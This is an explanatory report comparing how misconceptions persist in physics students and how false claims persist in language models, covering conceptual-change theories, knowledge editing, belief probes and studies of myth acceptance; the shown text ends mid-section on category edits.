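# Why learned misconceptions resist correction, in students and in language models

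## Misconceptions in students and false beliefs in language models

A misconception is a false belief that a learner uses to explain or predict things. In one of the best-known examples, students draw arrows for the forces on a coin that has been tossed straight up and is still rising. Ignoring air resistance, a physicist draws one arrow pointing down, for gravity. Many students add a larger upward arrow for a force left over from the throw, which they think must be stronger than gravity because the coin is still going up. *Cognitive Science and Science Education* (Carey, 1986) describes how students still draw the second arrow after a year of college physics in which they studied the relevant part of Newton's mechanics.

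Education researchers have spent more than forty years studying why beliefs like this one persist after teaching. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have a problem that looks similar. A model picks up false claims from its training text, and correcting its answer to one question can leave related answers unchanged.

The students' rule, in Carey's wording, is something like "no motion without a force causing it". Newton's rule is almost the same, with "acceleration" in place of "motion". A force changes an object's velocity, so a rising coin needs no force to keep it rising, and gravity alone slows it, stops it and brings it down. But the students' rule fits a sliding box rather well, because friction stops the box when nobody is pushing it.

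In *Common sense concepts about motion*, Halloun and Hestenes (1985) gave 478 university students the same multiple-choice test at the start and end of a semester of physics. Before the course, 65% showed at least once the belief that a moving object needs some impressed power to keep it going. After the course, 44% still did. Most of the students they interviewed could state Newton's laws on request, but usually could not see how the laws applied to the question. When asked why a projectile follows a parabola, one student reported learning in class that it does, "but I never understood why."

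A companion paper, *The initial knowledge state of college physics students* (Halloun and Hestenes, 1985), reports a gain of only 14% on the whole test, and the gain was the same under four lecturers with very different styles. One had twice won teaching awards and put great effort into demonstrations, while another was teaching the course for the first time and kept close to the textbook. These were conventional lecture courses at one American university, so the result is evidence against ordinary lecturing but doesn't show whether another kind of teaching would do better.

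### Gaps, slips and misconceptions

Many wrong answers don't come from misconceptions. A student may lack a piece of knowledge, such as the fact that the human heart has four chambers, an example Chi (2008) gives in *Three Types of Conceptual Change*. Telling the student fills the gap, because the student has no earlier idea that conflicts with it. A student may also know the right answer and still make a mistake. Olivier (1989), in *Handling Pupils' Misconceptions*, calls these mistakes slips and says that both experts and beginners make them, that they follow no pattern, and that people usually correct them unprompted.

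Misconceptions produce a pattern of wrong answers. Olivier reports a question from a South African mathematics competition that asked pupils to pick the largest of 0.62, 0.234, 0.4, 0.31 and 0.532. Only 38% chose 0.62, while 29% chose 0.532 and 25% chose 0.4, which leaves at most 8% for the other two numbers together. Careless mistakes would have been spread more widely. Olivier attributes each popular wrong answer to a rule that works for other kinds of numbers. Pupils who compare decimals as if they were whole numbers will choose 0.532, because 532 is bigger than 62. Pupils may also know from fractions that tenths are bigger than hundredths, and those who carry this over to decimals will take the shortest one, 0.4, to be the largest.

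A teacher can fill a gap in a pupil's knowledge by supplying the missing fact. But when the pupil has a misconception, Olivier warns that directly teaching the correct procedure may change what the pupil does for a while, and then the old way of thinking comes back.

Misconceptions also tend to occur in groups. The students' rule about force, for example, belongs with other everyday ideas about pushing, falling and stopping. Researchers use the term naive theory for a set of ideas about a domain, such as motion or living things, that people form before or apart from teaching. They disagree about how coherent these sets of ideas are.

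### Conceptual change

Conceptual change is learning that revises or reorganises a person's existing ideas rather than adding new ones. *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (Posner, Strike, Hewson and Gertzog, 1982) gave the most influential early account, using two terms from the psychologist Jean Piaget. In assimilation, a student uses existing concepts to deal with something new. In accommodation, the existing concepts are inadequate, and the student has to replace or reorganise the central ones.

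Assimilation can leave a misconception in place. Sinatra and Broughton (2011), in *Bridging Reading Comprehension and Conceptual Change in Science Education*, describe young children who learn that the earth is round and conclude that it is round like a pancake. These children accept what the teacher said but still believe the earth is flat.

To explain when accommodation happens instead, Posner and colleagues drew on the philosophy of science, especially the work of Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos on when scientists give up one theory for another. They proposed four conditions for accommodation.

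1. The learner must be dissatisfied with the old idea. People rarely rebuild their central concepts while they think a smaller repair will do, so they need to have met puzzles that the old idea cannot solve.
2. The new idea must be intelligible. The learner has to be able to form a coherent picture of what it claims, which takes more than knowing the words.
3. It must be plausible. It should look able to solve the puzzles that sank the old idea, and it should fit with the other things the learner knows. Physicists before the twentieth century resisted the geologists' great age for the earth partly because they knew of no source of energy that could have kept the sun burning for so long.
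4. It must be fruitful, in that it opens up new questions and applications.

Intelligibility is easy to achieve for the coin, since "only gravity acts" is simple to understand. Dissatisfaction is harder to produce, because students who draw the extra arrow still predict correctly that the coin will rise, slow down and fall. Watching the coin therefore gives them no reason to doubt their explanation.

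The four conditions form a theory of learning that draws on the history of science. The 1982 paper's interviews with physics students and instructors about Einstein's special relativity illustrate the theory more than they test it. One pair of interviews is still useful, because the person who did less with an explanation repeated it better. A student and a physics instructor, neither of whom had taught relativity, read the same explanation of how to synchronise distant clocks. The student repeated it fluently but never compared it with her own earlier attempt at the problem. The instructor gave a halting, partial version because he had been searching the passage for something that would fix the problem in his own solution.

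Researchers have since proposed many rival accounts. Research Outreach's *Conceptual change* (2022), a feature on the work of the science educator Patrice Potvin, counts at least 86 models of conceptual change in science learning. Most keep some form of the first condition, that the learner notices a conflict. Refutation texts are a teaching tool designed to make learners notice that conflict. They state a misconception, say that it is wrong and explain the correct idea.

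### How a language model comes to hold a claim

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a good model given "New Orleans is in" assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. A large model has many billions of weights.

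Pretraining is the first and largest stage of setting those weights. The developer runs a huge body of text through the model and, passage by passage, nudges the weights so that the token that really came next would get a higher probability another time. The quantity that this process drives down is the next-token loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

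Here θ stands for the model's weights, x₁ to x_T are the tokens of a text, and p_θ is the probability the model assigns to x_t based on the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss is therefore lower when the model assigns higher probability to whatever the writer wrote next.

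The formula for the loss has no term for truth. Suppose a question comes up many times in the training text, 70% of writers answer A and 30% answer B, and nothing in the context tells the two groups apart. The loss is then lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, whichever is right. Real text does contain clues about who is writing, and these seem to matter. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that when training claims conflict, which one a model adopts depends on how often each occurs or on how trustworthy its source looks.

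Herrmann and Levinstein think that a system trained only to predict words might also track the truth, because keeping track of what is true helps to predict what people will write. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for reproductive success and made them able to track the truth in some domains as a by-product. They think critics who conclude that such a system cannot know anything confuse the goal of a process with the means of reaching it. Their argument seems right, but when many people write the same false thing, predicting them well also means learning the false thing.

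This is also the first point where the comparison with students becomes weaker. The student's idea about the coin came from years of pushing and throwing things, whereas a language model trained on text gets the idea from what people have written. The training text usually also includes textbooks that correct the idea, so a pretrained model is seldom comparable to a student who hasn't yet had a physics lesson.

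### Three ways to correct a model

Developers who want to change what a finished model says about some matter have three main routes.

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Like pretraining, it adjusts the weights gradually, and nobody specifies in advance which weights should store a new claim. The data may be questions with the desired answers. Synthetic document fine-tuning uses many machine-written documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that all treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 such documents for a single claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

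Knowledge editing also changes the weights, but by a small, calculated alteration meant to change one fact or a batch of facts. The editor names a subject, the old completion and the new one. An example from Slocum and colleagues takes the best temperature for baking a cake and replaces 350°F, which is correct, with 450°F. (They use "knowledge editing" as a name for every method of changing what a model treats as fact, and call this one mechanistic editing.)

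In retrieval augmentation, a search system finds documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model receives, so that the answer can draw on them. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the model is the same as before once the documents are removed.

### What "belief" means for a model

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes a behavioural definition of belief from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes a claim if it consistently produces that claim, or text that agrees with it, when asked about it directly. This is easy to test, but it is a weak standard, because the physics students who could state Newton's laws on request would meet it.

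Philosophers usually require more than this for belief. According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), a belief is correct if it is true and incorrect if it is false, which separates believing from imagining. A model that writes a story set on a flat earth, for example, has made no mistake about the earth. Herrmann and Levinstein look for a state inside the model that marks sentences as true or false, and they set four requirements, each a matter of degree, for calling such a state belief-like. It should be accurate on settled matters, and coherent, so that rewording a sentence does not change whether it is marked true or false. It should also work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output.

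This report uses "belief" in a looser sense. Saying that a model believes a claim means that it behaves, across many settings, as if the claim were true, and implies nothing about experience. Slocum and colleagues have turned this consistency across settings into a measurable property they call belief depth. A belief is deep to the extent that the model uses it in related reasoning, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally as it does genuine knowledge.

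Testing that last property takes a tool that reads the model's internal state. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on those numbers, separately from the model. To build one for truth, the researcher runs many statements of known truth value through the model, records the activations h for each, and fits weights w and a constant b so that

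$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

comes out near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. Geometrically, the probe looks for a direction in the space of activations along which true and false statements separate. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a sentence.

The researcher can then apply the probe to a statement it was not trained on. Suppose a developer has trained a model to say that cakes bake at 450°F. If the probe now classifies that statement as true and the 350°F statement as false, the training has changed more than the wording of the model's answer. How much more depends on whether the probe detects truth or only something that correlated with truth in its training examples.

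### When an answer changes, what else has changed?

A corrected answer is the easiest thing to observe in a student or a language model, but the correction behind it may be shallow or deep. A shallow correction changes only the answer to the direct question, while a deep one lasts and also changes the inferences and decisions that depend on that answer. To test the baking model, Slocum and colleagues ask it for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of what a bakery spends on equipment maintenance. The last two requests never mention the temperature of a cake, yet hotter ovens would change a sensible answer to each. The coin problem similarly tests whether a student who can recite Newton's second law also reasons with it.

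A shallow correction may leave the old belief in place. Suppression means keeping an old belief from showing in what a learner says without removing it. People can also keep using information they know has been withdrawn, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. For example, someone who remembers that a newspaper retracted a story may still reason from the story a week later.

Teachers try to replace false ideas with true ones, but much of the evidence on models comes from doing the reverse. Slocum and colleagues mostly took a model that had the facts right and trained or edited it towards a falsehood. This makes for a clean experiment, because the researcher knows what the model held before and what it should say afterwards. But a great deal of other knowledge supports a true belief, and a falsehood such as the 450°F oven temperature conflicts with all of it. Correcting a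 model's real misconception might be easier, if the rest of what the model learned supports the correction, or harder, if the misconception has support of its own.

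## What misconceptions are made of

Two students may both draw an upward force on the rising coin, for different reasons. One may have a general theory of motion that they apply to coins, sledges and cannonballs alike. The other may only have a feeling that efforts wear off, prompted by seeing the coin slow down. A lesson that argues against a theory of motion won't help the second student, who doesn't have one.

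Researchers mainly describe naive ideas in one of three ways, as coherent theories, as loose fragments of intuition, or as mistakes in which the learner puts something in the wrong category. Each account comes with its own advice to teachers.

### Ideas as theories

In 1980 the psychologists Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green gave 47 students diagrams of balls moving along curves and asked where each ball would go once it was released. The correct path is straight in every case. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*, a news story from that year, reports that 33% of the students drew a curved path for a ball leaving a C-shaped tube, 51% for a ball leaving a spiral tube, and 30% for a ball whirled on a string. Thirty-two of the students had taken at least one physics course. Some explained in interviews that the tube or the string had given the ball a curving "momentum"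 that would eventually run out.

McCloskey later argued that answers like these come from a theory close to the medieval idea of impetus. In this theory, setting an object in motion gives it an internal force that keeps it moving but gradually drains away, so the object slows down and stops. The theory explains the answers about both the tossed coin and the tube, which is a large part of its appeal. If students really reason from it, their answers should be consistent from one problem to the next. It would also be a direct rival to Newton's theory, so a teacher should bring it into the open and argue students out of it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes McCloskey's work as hugely influential in education, where many people still think the main job of teaching physics is to find and remove wrong ideas.

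Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, found something similar in younger children. They asked pupils in the first, third and fifth grades about the shape of the earth. Many of the answers seemed to contradict each other. A child might say that the earth is round and then that it has an edge people could fall off. Most of the contradictions disappeared once Vosniadou and Brewer assumed that the child was consistently using a single mental model of the earth as something other than a sphere. (A mental model is an internal picture a person uses to work out answers.) PsyBlog's *How Children Learn the Earth Isn’t Flat* gives the numbers for the 60 children, who each answered 48 questions.

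| Model of the earth | What the child thinks | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | The earth is a ball, as scientists describe it | 23 |
| Hollow sphere | We live on flat ground inside a ball | 12 |
| Dual earth | We stand on a flat earth, and there is a round one in the sky | 8 |
| Flattened sphere | The ball has flat areas at the top and bottom where people can live | 4 |
| Rectangle or disc | The earth is flat and has an edge | 2 |
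| Mixed or unclear | No single model fits the answers | 11 |

Vosniadou and Brewer think the odd models come from presuppositions that children form in everyday life. Nobes, Frede and Panagiotaki (2022), critics of the theory, name two of them: the ground is flat, and things need support. A child who is sure of both and then hears that the earth is a ball can reconcile these ideas by putting the people inside the ball. Vosniadou and Brewer call such compromises synthetic models. On their account, more facts about the globe will only lead to more compromises until the child rethinks the presuppositions. A useful lesson would therefore explain why a huge ball looks flat from the ground and why nobody falls off the far side.

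The critics suspect that the method produced some of the models. Jarrett (2005), in *What on Earth*, reports Gavin Nobes and colleagues' objection that children may draw a flat earth simply because it is easier to draw. Panagiotaki, Nobes and Banerjee (2006), in *Is the world round or flat*, replaced drawings with multiple-choice questions and solid models to choose from. They tested 59 children aged 6 to 8, and even the youngest preferred the scientific answers. *Understanding the earth*, a web page on this research, lists studies from six countries that re-examined the question with other methods.

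Choosing is easier than explaining, though, because a child who has seen a globe can pick one out of a row without knowing how people stay on it. Still, if the critics are right, many of these children have gaps in their knowledge rather than misconceptions, and a teacher could fill those gaps by telling them the facts.

### Ideas as fragments

Andrea diSessa, an education researcher at Berkeley, argued at length in 1993 that intuitive physics consists of hundreds or thousands of small pieces, which he calls phenomenological primitives, or p-prims. He therefore thinks there is usually no theory to argue against. A p-prim is a bare sense of how things go, such as that more effort brings more result or that an effect dies away over time. Science-Education-Research's *Phenomenological primitives* describes the interviews with college physics students that led him to the idea. The students often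 seemed to start from an intuition and find words and reasons for it afterwards.

A p-prim can be right or wrong only when applied to a particular situation. "Closer means stronger" works well for a campfire, but it fails when a student uses it to explain summer by saying that the Earth is then nearer the sun. The mistake is that the p-prim comes to mind in the wrong situation, so removing it altogether wouldn't help the student.

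*A History of Conceptual Change Research* (diSessa, 2014) describes how students usually explain a ball toss. They say the hand gives the ball a force that overcomes gravity, the force dies away until it balances gravity at the top, and then gravity overcomes the force. McCloskey would see a single theory in this explanation, but diSessa thinks the student has combined three p-prims (overcoming, dying away and balancing) because each stage of the toss suggests one of them.

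He advises teachers to keep the pieces and use them better. The upward "force" in the students' explanation is roughly what physicists call momentum, and he regards balancing as a rough version of the conservation of energy. Finding and eliminating hundreds of wrong ideas one at a time would be hopeless anyway. Students also need to meet a concept in many settings, because learning to use it in one doesn't guarantee they will use it in the next. This is one reason concept inventories, the multiple-choice tests many physics departments use, ask about the same idea in several situations.

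### Ideas in the wrong category

Chi (2013), in *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It*, distinguishes misconceptions by how they are wrong. Inaccurate ideas give the wrong value for a property the thing has. Others attribute to the thing a kind of property it couldn't have. Chi calls these incommensurate with the correct idea and argues that they need a different sort of correction.

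The belief that the heart puts oxygen into the blood is merely inaccurate, because it names the wrong organ for a job the lungs do. Students tend to accept the correction whether a text says outright that the heart doesn't do this or says only that the lungs do. Chi calls this kind of correction belief revision.

Sometimes false beliefs form a coherent but flawed mental model. About half of the students in Chi's studies thought that blood travels in a single loop, from the heart to the body and back. It also travels in a second loop, from the heart to the lungs and back, to pick up oxygen. Students can add true facts to the single-loop model without correcting it. A student who reads that the right side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs may conclude that this blood delivers oxygen to the lungs, as it does to every other organ. Across several studies, Chi counted 22 students with the single-loop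 model, who each held between 5 and 35 correct beliefs about circulation.

Enough corrections can still transform the model. In one study, eight students with the single-loop model read a text about circulation while explaining it to themselves, and five ended up with the correct model. Eight students is very few, but Chi also cites Vosniadou and Brewer's study, in which 12 of 20 fifth-graders had arrived at a spherical earth. Another method is to show students a diagram of their own model next to a diagram of the correct one. Students who compared the two learned more than students who only explained the correct diagram to themselves.

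According to Chi, category mistakes are harder to correct, but not because of the size of the change. A child who thinks a whale is a fish will usually accept that it is a mammal, and will then expect it to breathe air. This correction is easy because the child can see that the category has to change and already has the category of mammals to move the whale into.

Students often treat force as a kind of stuff that a ball can contain, pass on and use up. In Chi's account, scientists see force and heat as processes. For some topics, students don't have the right category. Chi compares a V of aeroplanes, which the pilots fly because their leader told them to, with a V of geese, which forms because each goose looks for the easiest air to fly in. Diffusion works the same way as the V of geese, since oxygen moves from the lungs into the blood without anything directing it. Students who know only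 about processes with a leader or a sequence of steps have no category for diffusion, so the teacher has to teach them that category first.

### The three accounts tested on force and motion

These accounts suggest three different ways to teach the coin toss. A teacher following McCloskey would have students state the impetus theory, then show them something it gets wrong, such as a ball that leaves a curved tube in a straight line. A teacher following diSessa would tell students that their upward arrow is a reasonable picture of momentum, then work through tosses, pushes and collisions until they could tell momentum from force in every situation. Chi would begin by teaching what kind of thing a force is. She thinks that telling students "the coin contains no upward force" does little good, because they would still think of force as something a coin could contain.

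Chi and diSessa disagree here. A moving coin has momentum, which it can pass on or lose. Chi takes these same properties as signs of a category mistake when students attribute them to force. The diSessa lesson keeps the students' way of thinking but applies it to momentum, for which it is correct. That seems an advantage, although students would still need a new idea of force afterwards, and Chi's point applies fully to that idea.

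Chi's best evidence is a case from a 1988 study by Law and Ogborne, in which students wrote their ideas about motion as rules in the programming language Prolog. One student's rule was that gravity causes a thing's motion if no other external force is acting on it. She tested this on a falling apple, and the program didn't give gravity as the cause, because she had earlier listed weight as an external force. She changed the rule to leave gravity out of that list. Air currents were also on the list and caused the same problem, so she changed the rule again. She was willing to revise her rules, but every version assumed that motion needs something to supply a force, and her corrections changed only what that something was.

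This illustrates well why refuting one statement at a time can fail. But it doesn't favour Chi over McCloskey, because someone who thinks students hold naive theories would say that this student kept the core of her theory and changed only the details.

The argument between theories and fragments is easier to test, because we would expect consistent answers only if the theory view were right. Ioannides and Vosniadou (2002) found evidence for that view when they asked 105 children, from kindergarten to high school, 27 questions about force. Almost 90% kept to one of a few meanings of the word throughout. In *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004) followed the same procedure as closely as they could and failed to confirm the result. When they added new situations, the answers changed with features that the original study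 hadn't considered, and some preschoolers thought that the colour of a block affected the force.

The psychologist Michael Ranney asked people to draw the paths of a pendulum bob released in mid-swing and a trapeze artist who lets go in mid-swing. Only 20% gave matching answers. Even when people had said that the two situations were fundamentally similar, just 31% of their drawings matched.

The figures from 1980 support the same conclusion. Since 51% drew a curved path for the spiral tube and only 33% for the C-shaped one, at least 18% of the students must have changed their answer between the two tubes. Defenders of McCloskey's view could reply that students believe a spiral gives the ball more curving impetus because it has more turns. The effect of how the question is asked is harder to explain. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*,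 found that adults were better at picking out the correct path from the tube when they saw the ball moving than when they saw still pictures. *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* reports that accuracy also improved when people had to catch a real ball as it came out.

In *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986) gave the tube problem to children aged 4 to 12 and to college students. Preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, but school-aged children did worse. This is hard to explain if people simply pick up the curved-path idea by watching things move. It seems more likely that children work out a general rule for themselves and apply it too widely, which is closer to McCloskey's view.

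Defenders of coherence have other replies. Vosniadou and Brewer had already shown, in their work on ideas about the earth, that answers can look inconsistent even when they come from a consistent model. Vosniadou also claims less than McCloskey, since she accepts that naive theories differ from scientific ones and that the people who hold them don't know it. In work that diSessa and colleagues themselves cite, students' predictions about motion changed with the context while their explanations stayed fairly consistent. Perhaps people predict from whatever the situation brings to mind and then explain the prediction with a familiar story.

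On force and motion, the evidence favors the fragment account, mainly because a close replication did not reproduce the strongest result for coherence. But diSessa was testing a rival to his own theory, so a replication by someone with no stake would be stronger evidence. He and his colleagues also say that students' ideas are not random or chaotic, so the dispute is about how systematic those ideas are. The answer may vary by topic, since a child needs only a few ideas to have a complete model of the earth's shape but would need many more for mechanics.

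Classroom results don't settle the question either. Nearly all the teaching methods inspired by conceptual change research do some good, as diSessa notes in his history, and none is clearly better than the rest. Both sides also recommend similar methods, such as class discussion and analogies.

### What kind of false ideas do language models have?

Researchers developed these accounts to explain misconceptions in people. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a language model gives because such answers are likely in its training text. They wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a false belief, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot (the popular but false answer is arthritis). The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people.

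The larger models in that study were generally less truthful than the smaller ones, although they did better on similar questions that didn't involve a common misconception. The pretraining loss described earlier helps explain this, since predicting popular mistakes also lowers it. But these models date from the time of GPT-3, before developers routinely trained models to give accurate answers, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

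By 2025 the comparison with people had reversed. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked four models whether each of 50 well-known myths was true, such as that we use only 10% of our brains or that handwriting reveals personality. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. The two human figures used for comparison were 51% and 63%. However, all 50 statements count as false, so a model that answered "false" to everything would get a perfect score. Including some true but surprising statements would have made the test more informative.

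Koopman and Zuccon then asked each model to write a short passage defending a myth, and asked it about the myth again with such a passage in the prompt. Llama 3.3 now accepted 65% of the myths, Gemini 51% and GPT-4o 41%, while Llama 4 accepted only 4%. When the passage argued against the myth instead, three of the models accepted none and GPT-4o accepted 8%. Models also generally accepted more myths from a user who wrote "I truly believe" than from one who claimed to be very sceptical.

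Koopman and Zuccon conclude that the models' weights contain both the myth and its refutation, whereas people usually keep to one view. This is rather like diSessa's account, in which people have many ideas and use different ones in different contexts. The likeness is limited because a p-prim is a wordless intuition about how things behave, while these models had learned complete arguments for both sides. Also, a model that agrees with a passage in its prompt may just be following instructions.

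Liu and colleagues looked at how a model comes to have a misconception in the first place. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, trained three small models to make students' mistakes in algebra. They first trained each model to solve at least 90% of a set of linear equations correctly. Then they fine-tuned it on worked solutions containing one particular error. A typical error is to multiply only part of a bracket:

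$$a(bx + c) \rightarrow abx + c$$

A student with this misconception makes mistakes on equations with brackets but solves the others normally. As the models learned the error, they also got worse at equations where it couldn't apply. Adding correct solutions to the training data restored most of their accuracy on those equations, while the models still made the error where it did apply. For most errors, one correct example for every four wrong ones was enough to make a difference.

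Training on ten errors at once did not do the damage that training on one error did. With 100 to 800 examples of each error, the models learned the errors while their accuracy on ordinary problems rose from 93% to 98%. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing many kinds of mistakes helps a model tell wrong reasoning from right. A simpler explanation may be that several of the ten errors apply to the same type of equation, so the model can only succeed by paying attention to which error the prompt specifies. Training on a single error does not create the same need to tie the error to a particular request.

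The worked steps were essential for teaching the models the intended errors. When Liu and colleagues trained them on wrong final answers alone, the models reproduced those errors less than 30% of the time, regardless of the number of examples, and less than 1% of the time for some errors. A final answer doesn't show where the mistake occurred, so a model can fit it in many other ways.

None of the three accounts describes this very well. The trained error was a single rule, which resembles one of diSessa's fragments, but his fragments include a sense of when they apply, and the models had to learn that separately. The models were also small and learned faulty procedures from artificial data, so the study provides little evidence about false beliefs that come from pretraining. For those beliefs, Chi's account makes the testable prediction that edits that move a thing into a different category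 should be harder to make than edits that give it a new value.

The question of theories or fragments has a closer counterpart in work on whether a model that predicts well has learned the law behind what it predicts. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on the simulated orbits of planets, and it became good at predicting where a planet would go next. Kepler could also predict the planets' positions, and it took Newton to find the law that explains them:

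$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To test whether the model had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets. A model that already relied on Newton's law should do this well, but this model's predictions were poor. They then searched for the formula that best matched the forces it predicted. The formula looked nothing like Newton's, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. They concluded that the model had learned rules of thumb that worked for particular tasks.

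Such a model is much like students who can say what the coin will do but name the wrong forces. Vafa and colleagues trained theirs only on orbits, while a large language model's training text states Newton's law many times and shows people applying it. Their result therefore shows that good predictions are weak evidence that a large model has learned the law, but it doesn't show that the model lacks it.

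## What makes a belief hard to change

Some false beliefs disappear as soon as the learner hears the right answer. Students readily accept that the lungs, not the heart, put oxygen into the blood, but after a semester of physics many still think a moving object needs a force to keep moving. The difference depends partly on the kind of idea. Researchers have also studied how often the learner has met the idea, how much other knowledge relates to it, how confident the learner is and, for language models, how much training came before the correction.

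Nearly all the experiments on models replace a true fact with a false one, but the same causes would presumably make a false belief hard to change if it had the same kind of support.

### How often the learner has met it

Nobody can count how many times a student has seen a sliding box stop. Researchers could in principle count how often a claim appears in a language model's training text, because that text is a fixed collection of documents. But developers rarely release it, and searching it for a name finds only some of the relevant passages. For instance, a search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that just say "the team".

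Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, avoided this problem by training their own models, with up to a billion weights, on English Wikipedia. They first labelled the people, places and things in each passage, including indirect mentions such as "the team", so that they could count how often the subject and answer of a fact, such as France and Paris, occurred together.

To see which facts were hard to override, they put a false version in the prompt and let the model continue: "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". The override succeeded if the next word was "Rome". They tried up to 50 false answers per question. Each was the right type of answer and was mentioned alongside the subject somewhere in Wikipedia.

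Early in training, after 10,000 weight updates, the override worked 58% to 78% of the time. After about one pass through Wikipedia, it had become much harder for facts whose subject and answer had often occurred together. Rarer pairings stayed easier to override, but the success rate for them fell after the first pass, partly recovered in the middle of training and fell again at the end.

The false answer mattered too. Models adopted it less readily if it had often appeared with the subject, which is surprising because a familiar pairing might seem easier to accept. Perhaps a model trained on many passages about France and Rome has learned how the two are related, and that Rome is not the capital of France.

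This test didn't change the models' weights, and the models hadn't been trained to follow instructions. It therefore shows the prompt competing with learned associations, which is quite different from a learner weighing a correction. Even in these models, frequency is only part of the explanation. Gottesman and colleagues found that the models forgot about 5% of the facts that had appeared more than a thousand times, while learning 8% of those that had appeared ten times or fewer.

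Exposure alone is a poor explanation for people as well, since school-aged children did worse than preschoolers on the curved-tube problem.

### What else depends on it

A fact that comes up often is usually connected to many other facts, and those connections may protect it from correction more than repetition does. For example, the physicists who resisted the idea of a very old earth did so because of what they thought they knew about the sun.

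Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, studied this in Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They used two common knowledge editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, and measured the popularity of each fact in three ways: monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, the number of links the subject had in a large database of facts, and the number of two-step paths in that database between the subject and the answer.

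Popular facts were almost as easy to change as obscure ones when Ma and colleagues tested edits with each fact's standard prompt, but edits to popular facts failed much more often when they reworded the prompt. The number of links made the biggest difference. For the most connected facts, success on reworded prompts was about 21% below average with ROME and 13% below with MEMIT. The corresponding drops were 14% and 11% for the most viewed subjects, and 9% and 7% for the facts with the most two-step paths.

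A developer who checks an edit only with the standard prompt would therefore miss the problem. A developer who relies on the usual test sets would also miss it, because an edit meets little resistance when the model never knew the original fact. Ma and colleagues found that these sets consist mostly of obscure facts. On one of the main sets, the unedited model could recall only 57% of the original answers, even with worked examples in the prompt.

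They also looked at how a connected fact can undo an edit. After changing 50 facts, one at a time, they had GPT-4 play a user who chatted with the edited model about related matters. One edit made the model say that Richard Dawkins wrote *Misery*, a novel by Stephen King. When the conversation turned to Dawkins's work as a biologist, the model contradicted itself about the book. In 38% of the conversations the model went back to the original answer, and in another 22% it rejected the new answer without settling on either.

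More recent work suggests that related knowledge can also hinder learning. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) took facts about real concepts, such as dogs and love, and gave the concepts made-up names so that models would have to learn them afresh. They trained the models on each concept together with 100 others. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right answer an average probability of 0.89 when the other concepts were the least similar and 0.78 when they were the most similar. The other three models showed the same pattern.

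A corrected belief is very similar to at least one other belief, the one it replaces, so this kind of interference could affect correction. But the models had no earlier beliefs about the made-up names, so the experiment doesn't test how interference affects the correction of an existing belief.

Yao and colleagues also report that the concepts a model learned most strongly were the ones it forgot most during later training, which would suggest that learning a concept strongly does little to protect it from being forgotten. I am cautious about that result because of how they measured it.

 

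$$\text{learning} = s_1 - s_0 \qquad\qquad \text{forgetting} = s_1 - s_2$$

Here s₀, s₁ and s₂ are the model's scores for the right answer before it learned the concept, right after learning it, and after the later training. Both quantities contain s₁, so a concept with an unusually high s₁ will appear both well learned and badly forgotten, even if the high score was partly due to luck.

### Whether the change crosses a category

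On Chi's account, moving a thing into a different category should be harder than changing one of its properties. In *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) tested something close to this. They collected 99 category chains (for example, British Shorthair, cat, animal) and made two false edits from each. One edit reclassified the British Shorthair as a dog, which is still an animal. The other reclassified the cat as a plant.

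The study tested four editing methods on three models. The "cat is a plant" edits were significantly less successful in three of the twelve combinations of method and model: MEMIT on both sizes of GPT-2, and ROME on the larger one. There was no significant difference on any model with ordinary fine-tuning or with LoRA, a version that uses less computation by training only a small set of added weights. There was also none with any method on GPT-J, the largest of the three models.

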